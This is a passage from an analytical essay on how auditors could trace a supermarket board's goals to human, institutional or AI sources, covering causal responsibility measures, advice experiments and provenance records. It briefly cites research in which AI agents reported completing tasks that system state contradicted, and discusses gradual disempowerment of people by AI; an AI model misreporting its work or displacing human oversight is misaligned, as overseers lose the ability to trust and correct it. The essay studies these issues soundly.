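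SKAI seems to be in the opposite position to the supermarket's chatbot, with formal authority but perhaps little real authority. The news agency Fergana reported that SKAI's appointment brought the board to seven members. Under simple majority voting, one member's vote decides the result only when the other six split evenly. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that people would write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders would never learn how they framed them. If so, whoever writes the prompts may have more influence than SKAI's vote does. SKAI also draws on 17 years of board decisions, so it might mostly repeat the aims of earlier boards, and any goal it promoted would then come from them.

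The fund's larger aims come from the state. Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, notes that the prime minister chairs the board and that the government helps set the investment priorities of the companies the fund owns. Nurlan Zhakupov, the chief executive who introduced SKAI, lost his post after investigators detained him in November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offense. The government must now propose reforms to the fund, and it is unclear whether SKAI will keep its seat.

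Similar appointments go back at least to 2014, when the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures said that its algorithm VITAL would vote on investments. In 2024, Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company made its AI, Aiden Insight, a board observer without a vote. An auditor would learn more from checking who drafts the papers that the other directors read than from looking at these seats. Whether an AI's vote is valid and whether a person's approval counts as real involvement are legal questions.

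### Goals that nobody adopts

In all of these examples, somebody approved a proposal. An organization's operative goal can also change without a proposal. Henry Mintzberg and James Waters argued in *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985) that a strategy is a pattern in a stream of decisions. They called a strategy deliberate if the organization intended it and then carried it out, and emergent if the pattern formed without anyone intending it or despite people's intentions.

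Suppose the supermarket's buyers ask a chatbot every month which slow-selling products to replace, and it tends to suggest something slightly better and slightly more expensive. Each replacement is sensible and within a buyer's authority. If 2% of the remaining cheap products are replaced each month, fewer than half are left after three years. The chain now has a premium range that its board never discussed. An auditor examining any single replacement would find nothing odd, because a human buyer might easily have made the same choice.

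This happened at Intel without any AI. Robert Burgelman's study *Fading Memories* (1994) describes how the company moved from memory chips to microprocessors. Its planners allocated scarce factory capacity to the products with the highest margin per silicon wafer. Microprocessors earned more, so month by month they got more of the capacity, while senior executives still thought of Intel as a memory company. By the time those executives decided to leave the main memory business in the mid-1980s, the planners' rule had already brought about most of the change.

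Drift isn't always a failure. The rule was an institutional incentive, and it served Intel well. It was also written down, so anyone at Intel who wondered why the memory business was shrinking could have read the rule and worked out its consequences. The supermarket's buyers can't look up their chatbot's default leaning, and they may not know it has one.

### Caveats that disappear on the way to the board

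An aim can also change between the analysis and the vote. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this "qualification attrition", meaning that assumptions, doubts and conditions drop out as people and AI systems summarize one another's work. In his example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that Option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. The executives are told only that "analysis identifies Option A as optimal", though every summary along the way may have been reasonable.

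Hill calls the result a formation-authorisation gap, meaning the difference between the grounds needed to justify a decision and the grounds that the people approving it can still see, understand and challenge. The gap doesn't depend on the summary's length, since a hundred pages can bury the crucial condition that one page could keep. It can also arise when the AI states the condition clearly, because the condition may be lost afterwards.

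In this way, the supermarket can acquire a goal that no one recommended. The chatbot might write that a premium range makes sense as long as local incomes keep rising, and that the chain should otherwise stay cheap. If an assistant shortens this to "go premium", the board adopts the goal without its condition. Neither the chatbot's leanings nor anyone's ambition or bonus explains the omission. An auditor would have to compare successive drafts to find where the condition was dropped.

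Hill's paper is conceptual and has no data. He acknowledges that organizations lost caveats long before AI, but AI might make the problem worse by adding more summaries and making them look more complete. He usefully proposes testing whether a larger gap leads to less well-founded decisions even when the original analysis was equally good. If it doesn't, the concept adds little to the advice to read the full report.

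### Strategies that stop changing

Monitoring, the last of Fama and Jensen's steps, may fail to catch what ratification missed. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a theoretical paper in *Strategy Science*, suggests why. In its model, competing firms let AI agents choose their business models from enormous sets of options. Each agent predicts how the options will perform, picks one and learns from the results, but it sees results only for the options it has tried.

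Suppose the supermarket's agent correctly predicts that a premium chain will earn a 5% return, but wrongly believes that a discount chain would earn 2% when the true figure is 6%. It chooses premium and earns 5% every year, as forecast. The choice is the best one given the agent's beliefs, and because the agent never tries a discount chain, its mistake never comes to light. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The paper proves that markets run by such agents eventually settle close to one, and that new business models become rare long before the agents have tried everything in their catalogs.

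A manager could break the pattern by adding a new option to the catalog, which restarts the learning, but she has little reason to do so if profits are already high. The board would see accurate forecasts and steady returns, and would probably conclude that the strategy was working.

The agents in the model try to maximize the firm's market value, so the final aim still comes from people, and the agents get stuck only in how they pursue it. The paper acknowledges that people can get stuck in the same way, and that no company is known to have handed over its whole strategy to an AI. The result is most relevant to firms that let AI choose repeatedly from a fixed set of options, such as a chain that uses it to set prices or select products.

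### Would competition force people out?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the worry about drift to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, the dependence disappears and people's ability to steer weakens. AI may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to influence the law. People could eventually lose the ability to affect what happens to them, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

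Competition is the important step in this argument for a single company. A supermarket whose directors spend a week studying each pricing plan may lose customers to a rival that lets an AI change prices every hour. The directors then have to choose between checking less and losing those customers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, competition raises the cost of the board's attention.

One objection is that companies with bad aims also lose customers. If an AI moves the supermarket upmarket against its shoppers' wishes, they can go elsewhere, and the chain will have to change course or close. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that this protection depends on shoppers having money, which most of them earn by working. They put labor's share of US national income at around 60% and expect it to shrink as AI takes over jobs. But AI replacing that many workers would be a much larger change than boards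 taking advice from chatbots. For now, the objection seems strong for a supermarket with nearby rivals and much weaker for a monopoly or a government department, whose users can't easily leave.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, share much of the concern but do not think the outcome is inevitable. In their model, the cost of automating work falls quickly while the cost of checking it depends on scarce human time, so individual firms benefit from using unverified AI output. They think firms could also gain an advantage by becoming good at verification, especially if the law makes them pay for the harm their systems cause. They warn against relying on AI to do the checking, because it may miss the same errors as the system it checks. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue from theory about the future, so neither paper can establish how strong these pressures will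 be.

Even if competition pushes people out of decisions, the resulting goals may not come from AI. Rivalry between supermarkets, for example, might lead any capable model to recommend the same aim, and might have led human managers to it more slowly. The aim would then come from an institutional incentive, which a board would still face if it switched to a different chatbot.

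## How can the AI's share in a decision be calculated?

If the founder, the bonus scheme and the chatbot all pushed the supermarket toward its premium range, the board may want to know how much each contributed. The removal test gives only a yes or a no. Computer scientists, economists and psychologists have methods that produce a number, but the results differ, mostly because the methods measure different things.

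### A model with three pushes

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that state how some variables depend on others. Researchers usually draw it as a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For the supermarket, let F be 1 if the founder pushes for the premium range and 0 otherwise, and define B for the bonus scheme and A for the AI's advice in the same way. P is 1 if the chain adopts the range. Suppose it does so whenever at least two of the three push:

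P = 1 if F + B + A ≥ 2, and P = 0 otherwise.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. Setting A to 0 shows what the board would have done if the chatbot hadn't recommended the range. The equations work in only one direction, so setting P to 0, as a court might by blocking the plan, doesn't change the founder's taste.

Every judgment about causes then depends on the model used. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this an advantage, because people who accept the same definition of a cause can argue about which model better describes the facts. The two-out-of-three rule is invented, and a real auditor would have to justify a similar rule, perhaps by checking what happened to earlier proposals.

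### Credit when everyone pushes

Suppose F, B and A are all 1. If we remove any one push, two remain and the chain still goes premium. By the removal test, which lawyers call the but-for test, none of the three pushes caused the decision.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with this by allowing changes to other variables before applying the test. Without the founder's push, the chatbot's advice would have been decisive, because it would have raised the number of pushes from one to two. The advice therefore counts as a cause, and so do the other two pushes. A further condition excludes mere bystanders.

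Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* expresses this as a number. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that cause decisive. Here k is 1, so each push has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the paper's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, it would have been 1 for each of the six supporters.

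*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes a stricter version that lets us hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Under this version, the chatbot's advice alone is not a cause, but the advice and the founder's push together are, because removing both leaves only one push. The same is true of the other two pairs. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right. The stricter version seems more useful to the board because it shows that they would have had to remove two pushes to keep prices low.

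The three degrees of responsibility add up to 1.5, so they can't be shares, which must add up to 1. The Shapley value, which economists designed to divide a joint profit fairly, does give shares. We add the pushes one at a time, in every possible order, and credit the one that tips the decision in each order. There are six orders, and the second push always tips the decision. Each push comes second in two of the six, so each gets 1/3. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, divide responsibility among the players of a game in this way.

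If the founder doesn't push but the bonus scheme and the chatbot do, each of those two is decisive and the results change.

| Measure for the AI's advice | All three push | Only B and A push | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | A cause | Would the chain have stayed cheap without the advice? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 | How close was the advice to being decisive? |
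| Shapley share | 1/3 | 1/2 | How much of the credit goes to the advice if the shares must add up? |

The chatbot gives the same advice in both columns, and only the founder's behavior differs. An auditor who found a share of 1/3 one year and 1/2 the next therefore couldn't conclude that the chatbot had become more persuasive. Baier and colleagues warn against comparing their values across different plays of a game or different models. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) likewise suggests that such a number may mean little by itself, though such numbers can still be used to rank the causes.

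The AI's share can also depend on the decision rule. Suppose the chain goes premium only if the founder and at least one of the others push for it. If all three push, the founder's Shapley share is 2/3 and the AI's falls to 1/6, but the AI's degree of responsibility is still 1/2. The minutes might look the same under either rule.

Influences on a decision can also differ in strength. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. On his stricter definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. On the older definitions, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger could have dumped, say, 30 kilograms instead, but not if its only alternative was to dump nothing. Halpern isn't sure which answer is right. An auditor would have the same difficulty deciding whether a chatbot that mentioned the range once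 counts as a cause alongside a founder who argued for it all year.

All these measures treat the AI's advice as either present or absent. They cover whether the chain adopted the range, but not how specifically the AI's leanings determined what the range would be.

### The founder who would have proposed it anyway

The removal test also misses the chatbot's role if the founder was about to propose the range himself. Philosophers discuss an equivalent case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

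Halpern's solution is to add variables for what actually happened. For the supermarket, we add a variable for the founder's own proposal, which is 0 because the board had already acted. If we hold it at 0 and remove the chatbot's advice, the chain stays cheap, so the advice is a cause and the founder's readiness to propose the same thing isn't.

Baier and colleagues disagree, and hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. They point out that if two assassins shoot at the same person, we blame both, whichever bullet arrives first. This seems right for blame, but an auditor who wants to know where a plan came from needs to identify the actual cause, which in the rock example is the person whose rock hit the bottle.

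### When the bonus scheme shapes the prompt

So far, the three pushes have been independent. Now suppose the founder is still pushing, but the executives mention their bonuses in the prompt, and the chatbot recommends a premium range only because they do. The model now has an arrow from B to A, with the equation A = B.

Removing the chatbot's advice doesn't change the decision, because the founder and the bonus scheme are enough to produce it. Removing the bonus scheme also removes the advice, which leaves only the founder, so the chain stays cheap. If we divide the credit between the two independent sources, the founder and the bonus scheme, the bonus scheme gets all of it, because it controls two of the three influences on the decision and those two are enough. An auditor who overlooked the bonus scheme's effect on the advice would have given 1/3 each to the AI and the founder, but both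 thirds belong to the bonus scheme.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes what a variable adds from what it inherits. In one example, three authors write a document in turn, each adding a section. Someone who doesn't know about the earlier authors might credit the last one with the whole text. The paper's measure counts only what each variable adds, so a chatbot that only passes on the bonus scheme contributes nothing. But Janzing and colleagues also accept another sense of influence, in which the last author shares the blame for errors in the earlier sections because they could have corrected them. A chatbot that could have questioned the bonus scheme, but didn't, has influence in that sense.

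The bonus scheme now influences the board along two paths, one through the managers' lobbying and one through the chatbot. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) shows how to separate such paths. In one of its examples, an applicant's sex may influence an employer's hiring decision directly or through the applicant's qualifications, and only the direct influence counts as discrimination. To isolate one path, we give the variable on the other path the value it would have had without the original cause. For the lobbying path, the managers keep their bonuses but the chatbot gets a prompt that doesn't mention the bonuses. For the chatbot's path, the managers have flat salaries but the prompt describes the bonuses.

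| How the bonus scheme acts | If the founder pushes | If the founder doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Along both paths | Premium | Premium |
| Only through lobbying | Premium | Cheap |
| Only through the chatbot | Premium | Cheap |
| Not at all | Cheap | Cheap |

If the founder pushes, either path alone is enough, so adding their effects would count the same effect twice. If the founder doesn't push, neither path alone is enough, so adding their separate effects gives zero even though the scheme changed the outcome. The percentages a report assigns to each path may therefore not add up to 100%.

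Pearl notes that measuring effects like these usually requires observing the same people with and without the cause, which is rarely possible. Measuring them is easier with a chatbot, because an auditor can rerun the prompt without the sentence about bonuses. Suppose the model recommends a premium range in 90 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 30 of 100 without it. The sentence accounts for 60 of the 90 recommendations, and the other 30 come from the AI's default leaning or from something else in the prompt. The auditor can't rerun the board meeting, so they can only estimate how much the advice affected the vote.

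### What each party should have known

Some researchers want the calculation to reflect what people knew as well as what they caused. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, roughly the responsibility a party could expect to bear given its beliefs. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle is loaded, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, assign blame to a group based on such beliefs and divide it among the members using the Shapley value.

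In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that Shapley shares tend to blame whoever contributes most to a task, and that these methods are based on what would actually have happened rather than on what a trustworthy AI ought to have considered. They define an action's blameworthiness as how much more likely it makes a bad outcome than a reference action would. For example, if letting an AI screen patients raises the rate of wrong diagnoses from 10% to 16%, the decision to use it has a blameworthiness of 0.06. They reduce this figure if the AI saves time or money.

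For individual errors, Qi and colleagues consider a system in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a person. They tested this on chest X-rays, using a weaker image classifier as the AI and a stronger one as a stand-in for the doctor. The system made 158 errors. The doctor alone would have avoided 73 of them, and they attribute these to the AI and the designers of the flagging mechanism. The doctor would also have made the other 85. Of these, they attribute the two that the AI flagged to the doctor and the 83 that it didn't flag to the AI and the designers, even though flagging them would have changed nothing.

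More than half of the errors thus fall on parties who made no difference to the result. This can be defended as a way of assigning responsibility, since an AI should ask for help when it might be wrong, but it would mislead an auditor looking for the source of a goal. If the supermarket's chatbot failed to mention that many shoppers couldn't afford the premium range, the omission might count against the chatbot under Qi and colleagues' reasoning, even if the directors would have gone ahead anyway. Their method also needs an outcome that everyone agrees is bad, but the directors may still disagree about whether the premium range is a mistake.

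Qi and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future research. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) study them in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, using a simulated patient with sepsis whom a clinician and an AI treat together over many steps. The treatment fails, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. About 46% of the override's effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest from changes in the patient's condition. The treatment resembles a strategy that develops over months of meetings and prompts. However, unlike a simulator, a supermarket can't provide the full causal model of every step or meet the strong assumptions about chance that the calculation requires.

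In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) allow for differences in ability when dividing responsibility. In their example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and will certainly crash if neither brakes. Braking would fail with a probability of 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second, so even if both braked, the probability of a crash would be 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib exclude this unavoidable risk and divide the remaining 0.88 between the cars using the Shapley method. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was better able to stop. By the same logic, directors who could easily have tested the chatbot's forecast would bear more responsibility than directors who couldn't.

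It is unclear whether any of these formulas match ordinary judgment. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the degree of responsibility broadly captures how people allocate responsibility. But *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) described cases in which a human told an AI to hack bank accounts for profit, or an AI told a human to. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI in both cases. The formulas above treat humans and AIs alike, so directors asked to estimate the AI's share may well give a lower figure than the auditor's model.

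### Recording a judgment before the advice

An organization that plans ahead can measure influence as it happens. Psychologists who study advice use a score called the weight of advice:

(final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment).

Suppose an executive plans to spend $20 million on the premium range. The chatbot recommends $50 million and she settles on $44 million. The recommendation was $30 million above her plan and she raised her figure by $24 million, so the score is 24/30, or 0.8. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had followed it completely.

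The score can be calculated only if her $20 million plan was recorded before she saw the advice. It is also unreliable when the advice is close to the plan. An executive who plans to spend $49 million, is advised to spend $50 million and spends $52 million scores 3. If the advice matches the plan exactly, the score is undefined, even though the advice may have settled her doubts. The executive who planned to spend $20 million might also have changed her mind without any advice. If similar executives typically go from $20 million to $26 million when they reconsider on their own, the advice accounts for only about $18 million of her $24 million increase.

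The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that a chatbot adapts its advice to the person asking. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues told participants that they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. When the researchers put the decision directly to ChatGPT-5.5, it gave away the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to the human advisers' average of £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model's advice resembled the human advisers' because it accommodated the user's perspective. A high weight of advice could therefore partly reflect an executive's own view, which the chatbot had accommodated. In about 36% of its conversations, the chatbot suggested no amount, so the formula couldn't have produced a score.

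### Withholding the advice at random

Maier and colleagues also measured influence by randomly assigning people to discuss the donation with the chatbot, with another person or with nobody. The 572 participants included the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But participants rated the chatbot as considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. People's ratings of how persuasive an AI is may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on what they do.

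The study doesn't rule out an effect of the chatbot, because the donations varied enough that the results are compatible with an average drop of about £10. An average can also hide large changes in both directions. Two people who talked to the chatbot cut their planned donations by £96 and £73, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have done so without it.

Other recent studies measure influence on what people write. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with a chatbot and then wrote advice about it. The researchers compared each text with the messages from the participant's own chatbot and with those from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The second comparison accounted for the similarity expected between texts on the same topic. They concluded that people had taken language from their own chatbot.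 An auditor could compare the supermarket's strategy paper with the chain's own chat logs and with another chain's. But if the model recommends a premium range to every chain, the recommendation will appear in both sets of logs, and the comparison will miss the default leaning that the auditor is looking for.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) introduces CoTrace, a method for tracing how a person and an AI shape the goals and requirements of their work during a conversation. According to the summary of its findings in *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), the AI may have had limited influence on the overall direction but more on detailed requirements, which users didn't always notice. This is mildly reassuring about the choice to go premium, but less so about the many small choices that can cause a chain to drift. The reasons an AI gives also matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites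 an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly.

One-off strategic choices are hard to measure in any of these ways. The supermarket chain changes its strategy perhaps once in forty years, so there is no group of similar decisions to randomize. Even an experiment on 200 chains would give only an average effect, and this chain might be an exception. A board is also unlikely to give up advice on its most important decision just to measure the effect, and if it did, a director could still consult a chatbot at home. Calculating the weight of advice requires a numerical answer and a prior opinion, but executives who ask a chatbot what the chain should aim for may have neither. Before opening the chatbot, they could write down their preferred strategies and how confident they are in each. This would at least show whether the final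 aim was on anyone's list, although writing the list might change what they ask.

The AI's share is easier to calculate for smaller, repeated decisions. The chain could let its buyers use the chatbot in 200 randomly chosen product categories and not in 200 others. Suppose that after a year the buyers have moved upmarket in 60 of the categories with advice and 36 of those without. If the groups are otherwise alike, at most about 36 of the 60 would have gone upmarket without the advice, so it was necessary in at least about 24. The experiment can't identify which ones. Buyers who share an office might pass the chatbot's ideas on to colleagues in the other group, which would make its influence look smaller than it is.

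## What records would let an auditor trace a decision to its source?

Decision provenance is a record of the inputs, steps and actors that led to a decision. An auditor can calculate how much weight an executive gave an AI's advice only if the executive wrote down her plan before seeing the advice. Most of the other measures also depend on details that people forget or delete, such as the exact prompt.

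*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed keeping records that trace decisions through computer systems that pass data to one another. Scientists already recorded where their data came from and how they processed it, so that others could reproduce their results. The paper proposed similar records for "decision pipelines", covering the inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its flow-on effects, even when the parts belong to different organizations. In one example, a model makes predictions from sensor data and stores them in a database. Another program then passes a stored prediction to a second model, which triggers an action. If the sensor is faulty, someone who examines only the second model may find nothing wrong.

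Much of the research on accountability at the time tried to explain how individual algorithms work. Singh and colleagues think provenance complements this research by showing investigators which part of the chain to examine. At the supermarket, even a perfect explanation of the chatbot's output wouldn't reveal that an assistant had cut an important condition before the board saw the plan.

Disclosed provenance comes from instructions that programmers build into an application, so it captures only what they thought to record in advance. Observed provenance comes from the underlying platform, such as an operating system that logs every flow of data between programs. It misses less but produces far more material. Software can't observe what employees intend, so Singh and colleagues expect that people will have to enter some of this by hand. This seriously limits an auditor who wants to know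 what the founder intended.

### Drawing the supermarket's decision

PROV is a format for provenance records from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* describes its three main elements. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a dataset. An activity is something that happens and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organization or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened. W3C's *PROV Primer* illustrates the format with a newspaper article called "Crime rises in cities". In the Physiome Project's copy of the example, one activity combines a dataset with a list of regions, and another turns the result into a chart. A reader who doubts the chart can follow the links back to the dataset.

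The supermarket's decision might look like this in PROV.

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a memo | The founder's old letters | Memo calling for better food | Founder |
| Setting bonuses | Last year's accounts | Bonus contracts based on margin | Pay committee |
| Writing the prompt | Memo, bonus contracts | Prompt | Chief executive |
| Drafting the plan | Prompt, system instructions | Draft plan with three options | Chatbot |
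| Shortening the plan | Draft plan | Two-page board paper | Assistant |
| Voting | Board paper | Resolution to go premium | Board |

System instructions are standing orders that a developer or company adds to every conversation, often without the user seeing them.

PROV has a named relation for each link. The resolution *wasGeneratedBy* the vote, the vote *used* the board paper, and the board paper *wasDerivedFrom* the draft plan. An auditor can follow these links from the resolution back past the chatbot to its prompt, and from there to the memo and the bonus contracts, which people wrote.

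However, *used* only means that something was an input. Unlike the arrows in a structural causal model, PROV's links don't show what would happen if that input changed. The record would look the same whether the chatbot recommended a premium range because of the bonus contracts or would have recommended one to any chain. To find out which, the auditor would need to take the prompt from the record and replay it without the bonus contracts.

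### What the record has to contain

PROV provides a format, but the organization must decide what to record. Norval, Cobbe and Singh argue in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) that records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to need them. They also want records of organizational choices, such as who decided to use a system and what checks they made. To separate the human, institutional and AI sources of a goal, an auditor would need at least the following records.

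| Record | Question it answers | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| The aim as first stated, with a name and date | Did a person propose the aim before the AI did? | The order in which people and the AI proposed it |
| A human judgment made before the advice | How far did the advice move people? | The starting point for measuring influence |
| The full prompt, with system instructions and uploaded files | Did anyone ask for this aim or describe an incentive for it? | A way to separate the AI's leanings from the request |
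| The model's version and settings | Which system gave the advice? | The ability to test the same system again |
| The options generated and dropped | Who narrowed the choice? | Evidence that a low-price option ever existed |
| The edits between drafts | Who added or removed each part? | The point at which an aim or condition changed |
| Overrides, with reasons | When did people reject the advice? | Evidence that people were exercising judgment |
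| The incentives in force at the time | Who stood to gain? | The influence of pay schemes and targets |

Dates help an auditor work out where an aim came from. If the founder's memo is dated March 3 and the first prompt March 10, the founder's aim came first. If the premium range first appears in the chatbot's reply on March 10, the chatbot is a more likely source, although the founder may have talked about better food for years without writing it down.

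The list of dropped options can change how an auditor interprets the same board paper. If all three options in the paper lead upmarket, the chatbot may seem to have settled the direction. But if the chatbot suggested five options and the chief executive deleted the two that kept prices low, she narrowed the choice herself.

A record of overrides can be hard to interpret, because a board that never rejects the chatbot's advice may agree with it or may not be reading it. Recorded reasons help, since a director who rejects a plan over its estimate of refit costs has evidently read at least that part. The auditor also needs the model's exact version, because a developer may change the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name. Without the version, an auditor who reruns the board's prompts a year later could be testing a different model from the one that advised the board.

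### How an AI ranking limits what people see

An organization can lose some of this evidence because of how it introduces AI, no matter what it logs. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, examined a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. They interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the tool's provider for more than ten hours in total, then mapped the information available at each step. In the existing process for senior jobs, recruiters and the hiring manager scored applications independently on a four-point scale before meeting to agree on a shortlist. The tool would interview candidates by chat, score their answers and rank them. The study compares three ways of adding it to this process.

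| Integration | What the tool replaces | What people judge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Collecting applications and checking mandatory requirements | All remaining candidates, whom they score themselves |
| Intermediate | Also the independent human scoring | All remaining candidates, but starting from the AI's ranking and scores |
| Full | Also the shortlist meeting | Only candidates above a cutoff in the AI's ranking |

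The tool is the same in each case. With intermediate integration, people still choose the shortlist, but without first forming their own opinions of the candidates. Brännström and colleagues expect the AI's ranking to anchor the discussion, because accepting it takes no effort, while overriding it means consulting each candidate's detailed scores. With full integration, the hiring manager has a real choice among the finalists but can't reconsider anyone below the cutoff.

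The study also assessed whether people could answer the questions their jobs raise. Without the tool, a hiring manager could fully answer "Can I justify this candidate over the others?", but with intermediate integration, only partly. But the tool improved some records. The municipality kept only personal notes and limited scores from its informal meetings, so an HR manager couldn't use the records to work out how staff had reached a decision. With intermediate integration, she partly could. An organization can therefore gain logs while losing the independent human judgments that would show how much the AI changed the decision. The same could happen at the supermarket if the chatbot ranked possible strategies before the directors did.

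An auditor could also mistake human judgment for the AI's. The provider sent a minority of candidates to outsourced human scorers, but the results didn't show which ones, so a recruiter would probably have assumed the AI had scored them all. After the assessment, the provider had to disclose these cases, and the municipality introduced logging for informal decisions.

The municipality hadn't yet installed the tool, so the effects on people's judgment are predictions based on one organization's process. Brännström also co-owns the firm that carried out the paid assessment. But the loss of independent scores results from how the process works, even if the prediction about anchoring is wrong.

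### Recording what an AI agent does

Records become more complicated when an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, perhaps searching files and consulting other systems. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, objects that the audit trail for such systems is usually reconstructed from prompts and outputs. Seck's design, Cognitive Core, creates the record as it works. It uses nine kinds of step, such as retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging a conclusion. Each step must produce an output in a set format, which the system adds to a ledger. The output of an investigation step, for example, must list the hypotheses tested and what evidence was missing. The system also assigns each case a level of review, and at the two strictest levels it stops and waits for a person.

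Seck tested the design on 11 appeals in which patients sought approval for medical treatment. He reports that it decided ten correctly, compared with six and five for two standard agent designs. The paper describes two errors by Cognitive Core, though this score implies only one, and says it held both cases for human review. The other two designs made their errors without asking for any review. The result is promising, but the test was very small and didn't measure whether an auditor could use the ledger to trace an aim. A field labeled "reasoning" contains only what the model wrote, which may not be what determined its answer. The list of documents the model retrieved is probably more reliable evidence.

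Cognitive Core's ledger is tamper-evident, meaning that later changes leave detectable traces. It uses SHA-256, a hash function that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one comma produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = SHA-256(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1).

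Suppose an executive later deletes a sentence about bonuses from entry 3. The entry's new fingerprint no longer matches the one stored with entry 4, so to hide the change she has to recalculate entry 4's fingerprint, then entry 5's, and so on to the end. Someone who controls the whole ledger could do this quickly, so the supermarket should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor, who could detect a rewritten chain. But a hash chain can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, or that nobody left anything out.

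### How the record can mislead

A chief executive might ask a chatbot on her own phone for a new strategy, copy the answer into a memo and upload the memo to the company's approved AI tool. The official record would then begin with a memo in her name, and an auditor would probably attribute the strategy to her. Observed provenance wouldn't help, because it covers only the systems where it is installed. Banning private chatbots could reduce their use but would also give people a reason to hide it.

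Conversations between people create a similar gap. PROV has a relation for communication between activities, which prov, a software library for writing such records, calls *wasInformedBy*. An auditor could use it to note that the founder's phone call to a director informed the vote, even if nobody recorded what he said. Such gaps matter because, as Brännström and colleagues show, a record that A led to B through X can't establish that X contributed to B if A could also have led to B by an unrecorded route. X may have been only a side effect. If the founder could have persuaded the directors over dinner, finding the chatbot's plan in the board papers doesn't prove that the plan persuaded anyone.

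A log is also less reliable if the AI under audit writes it. Seck cites research by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system contradicted their reports. A record of the agent's actions kept by a separate platform would be more trustworthy, but whoever runs the platform may also have something to hide. Singh and colleagues point out that provenance records can expose an organization to serious consequences or help clear it of blame. Either possibility gives the organization a reason to influence what is recorded.

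Keeping a full record would also take a lot of staff time. Suppose the supermarket has 40 buyers who each consult a chatbot ten times a month, or 14,400 times in three years. Saving the prompts automatically may take little effort, but if each buyer first spends two minutes writing down what they would do without advice, that would take 480 hours in total. The chain could instead ask for these judgments in a random one in twenty conversations, which would take about 24 hours. That sample should reveal a strong tendency in the buyers' repeated choices, though it would miss most individual cases. A full record makes more sense for a decision that the board makes once in forty years.

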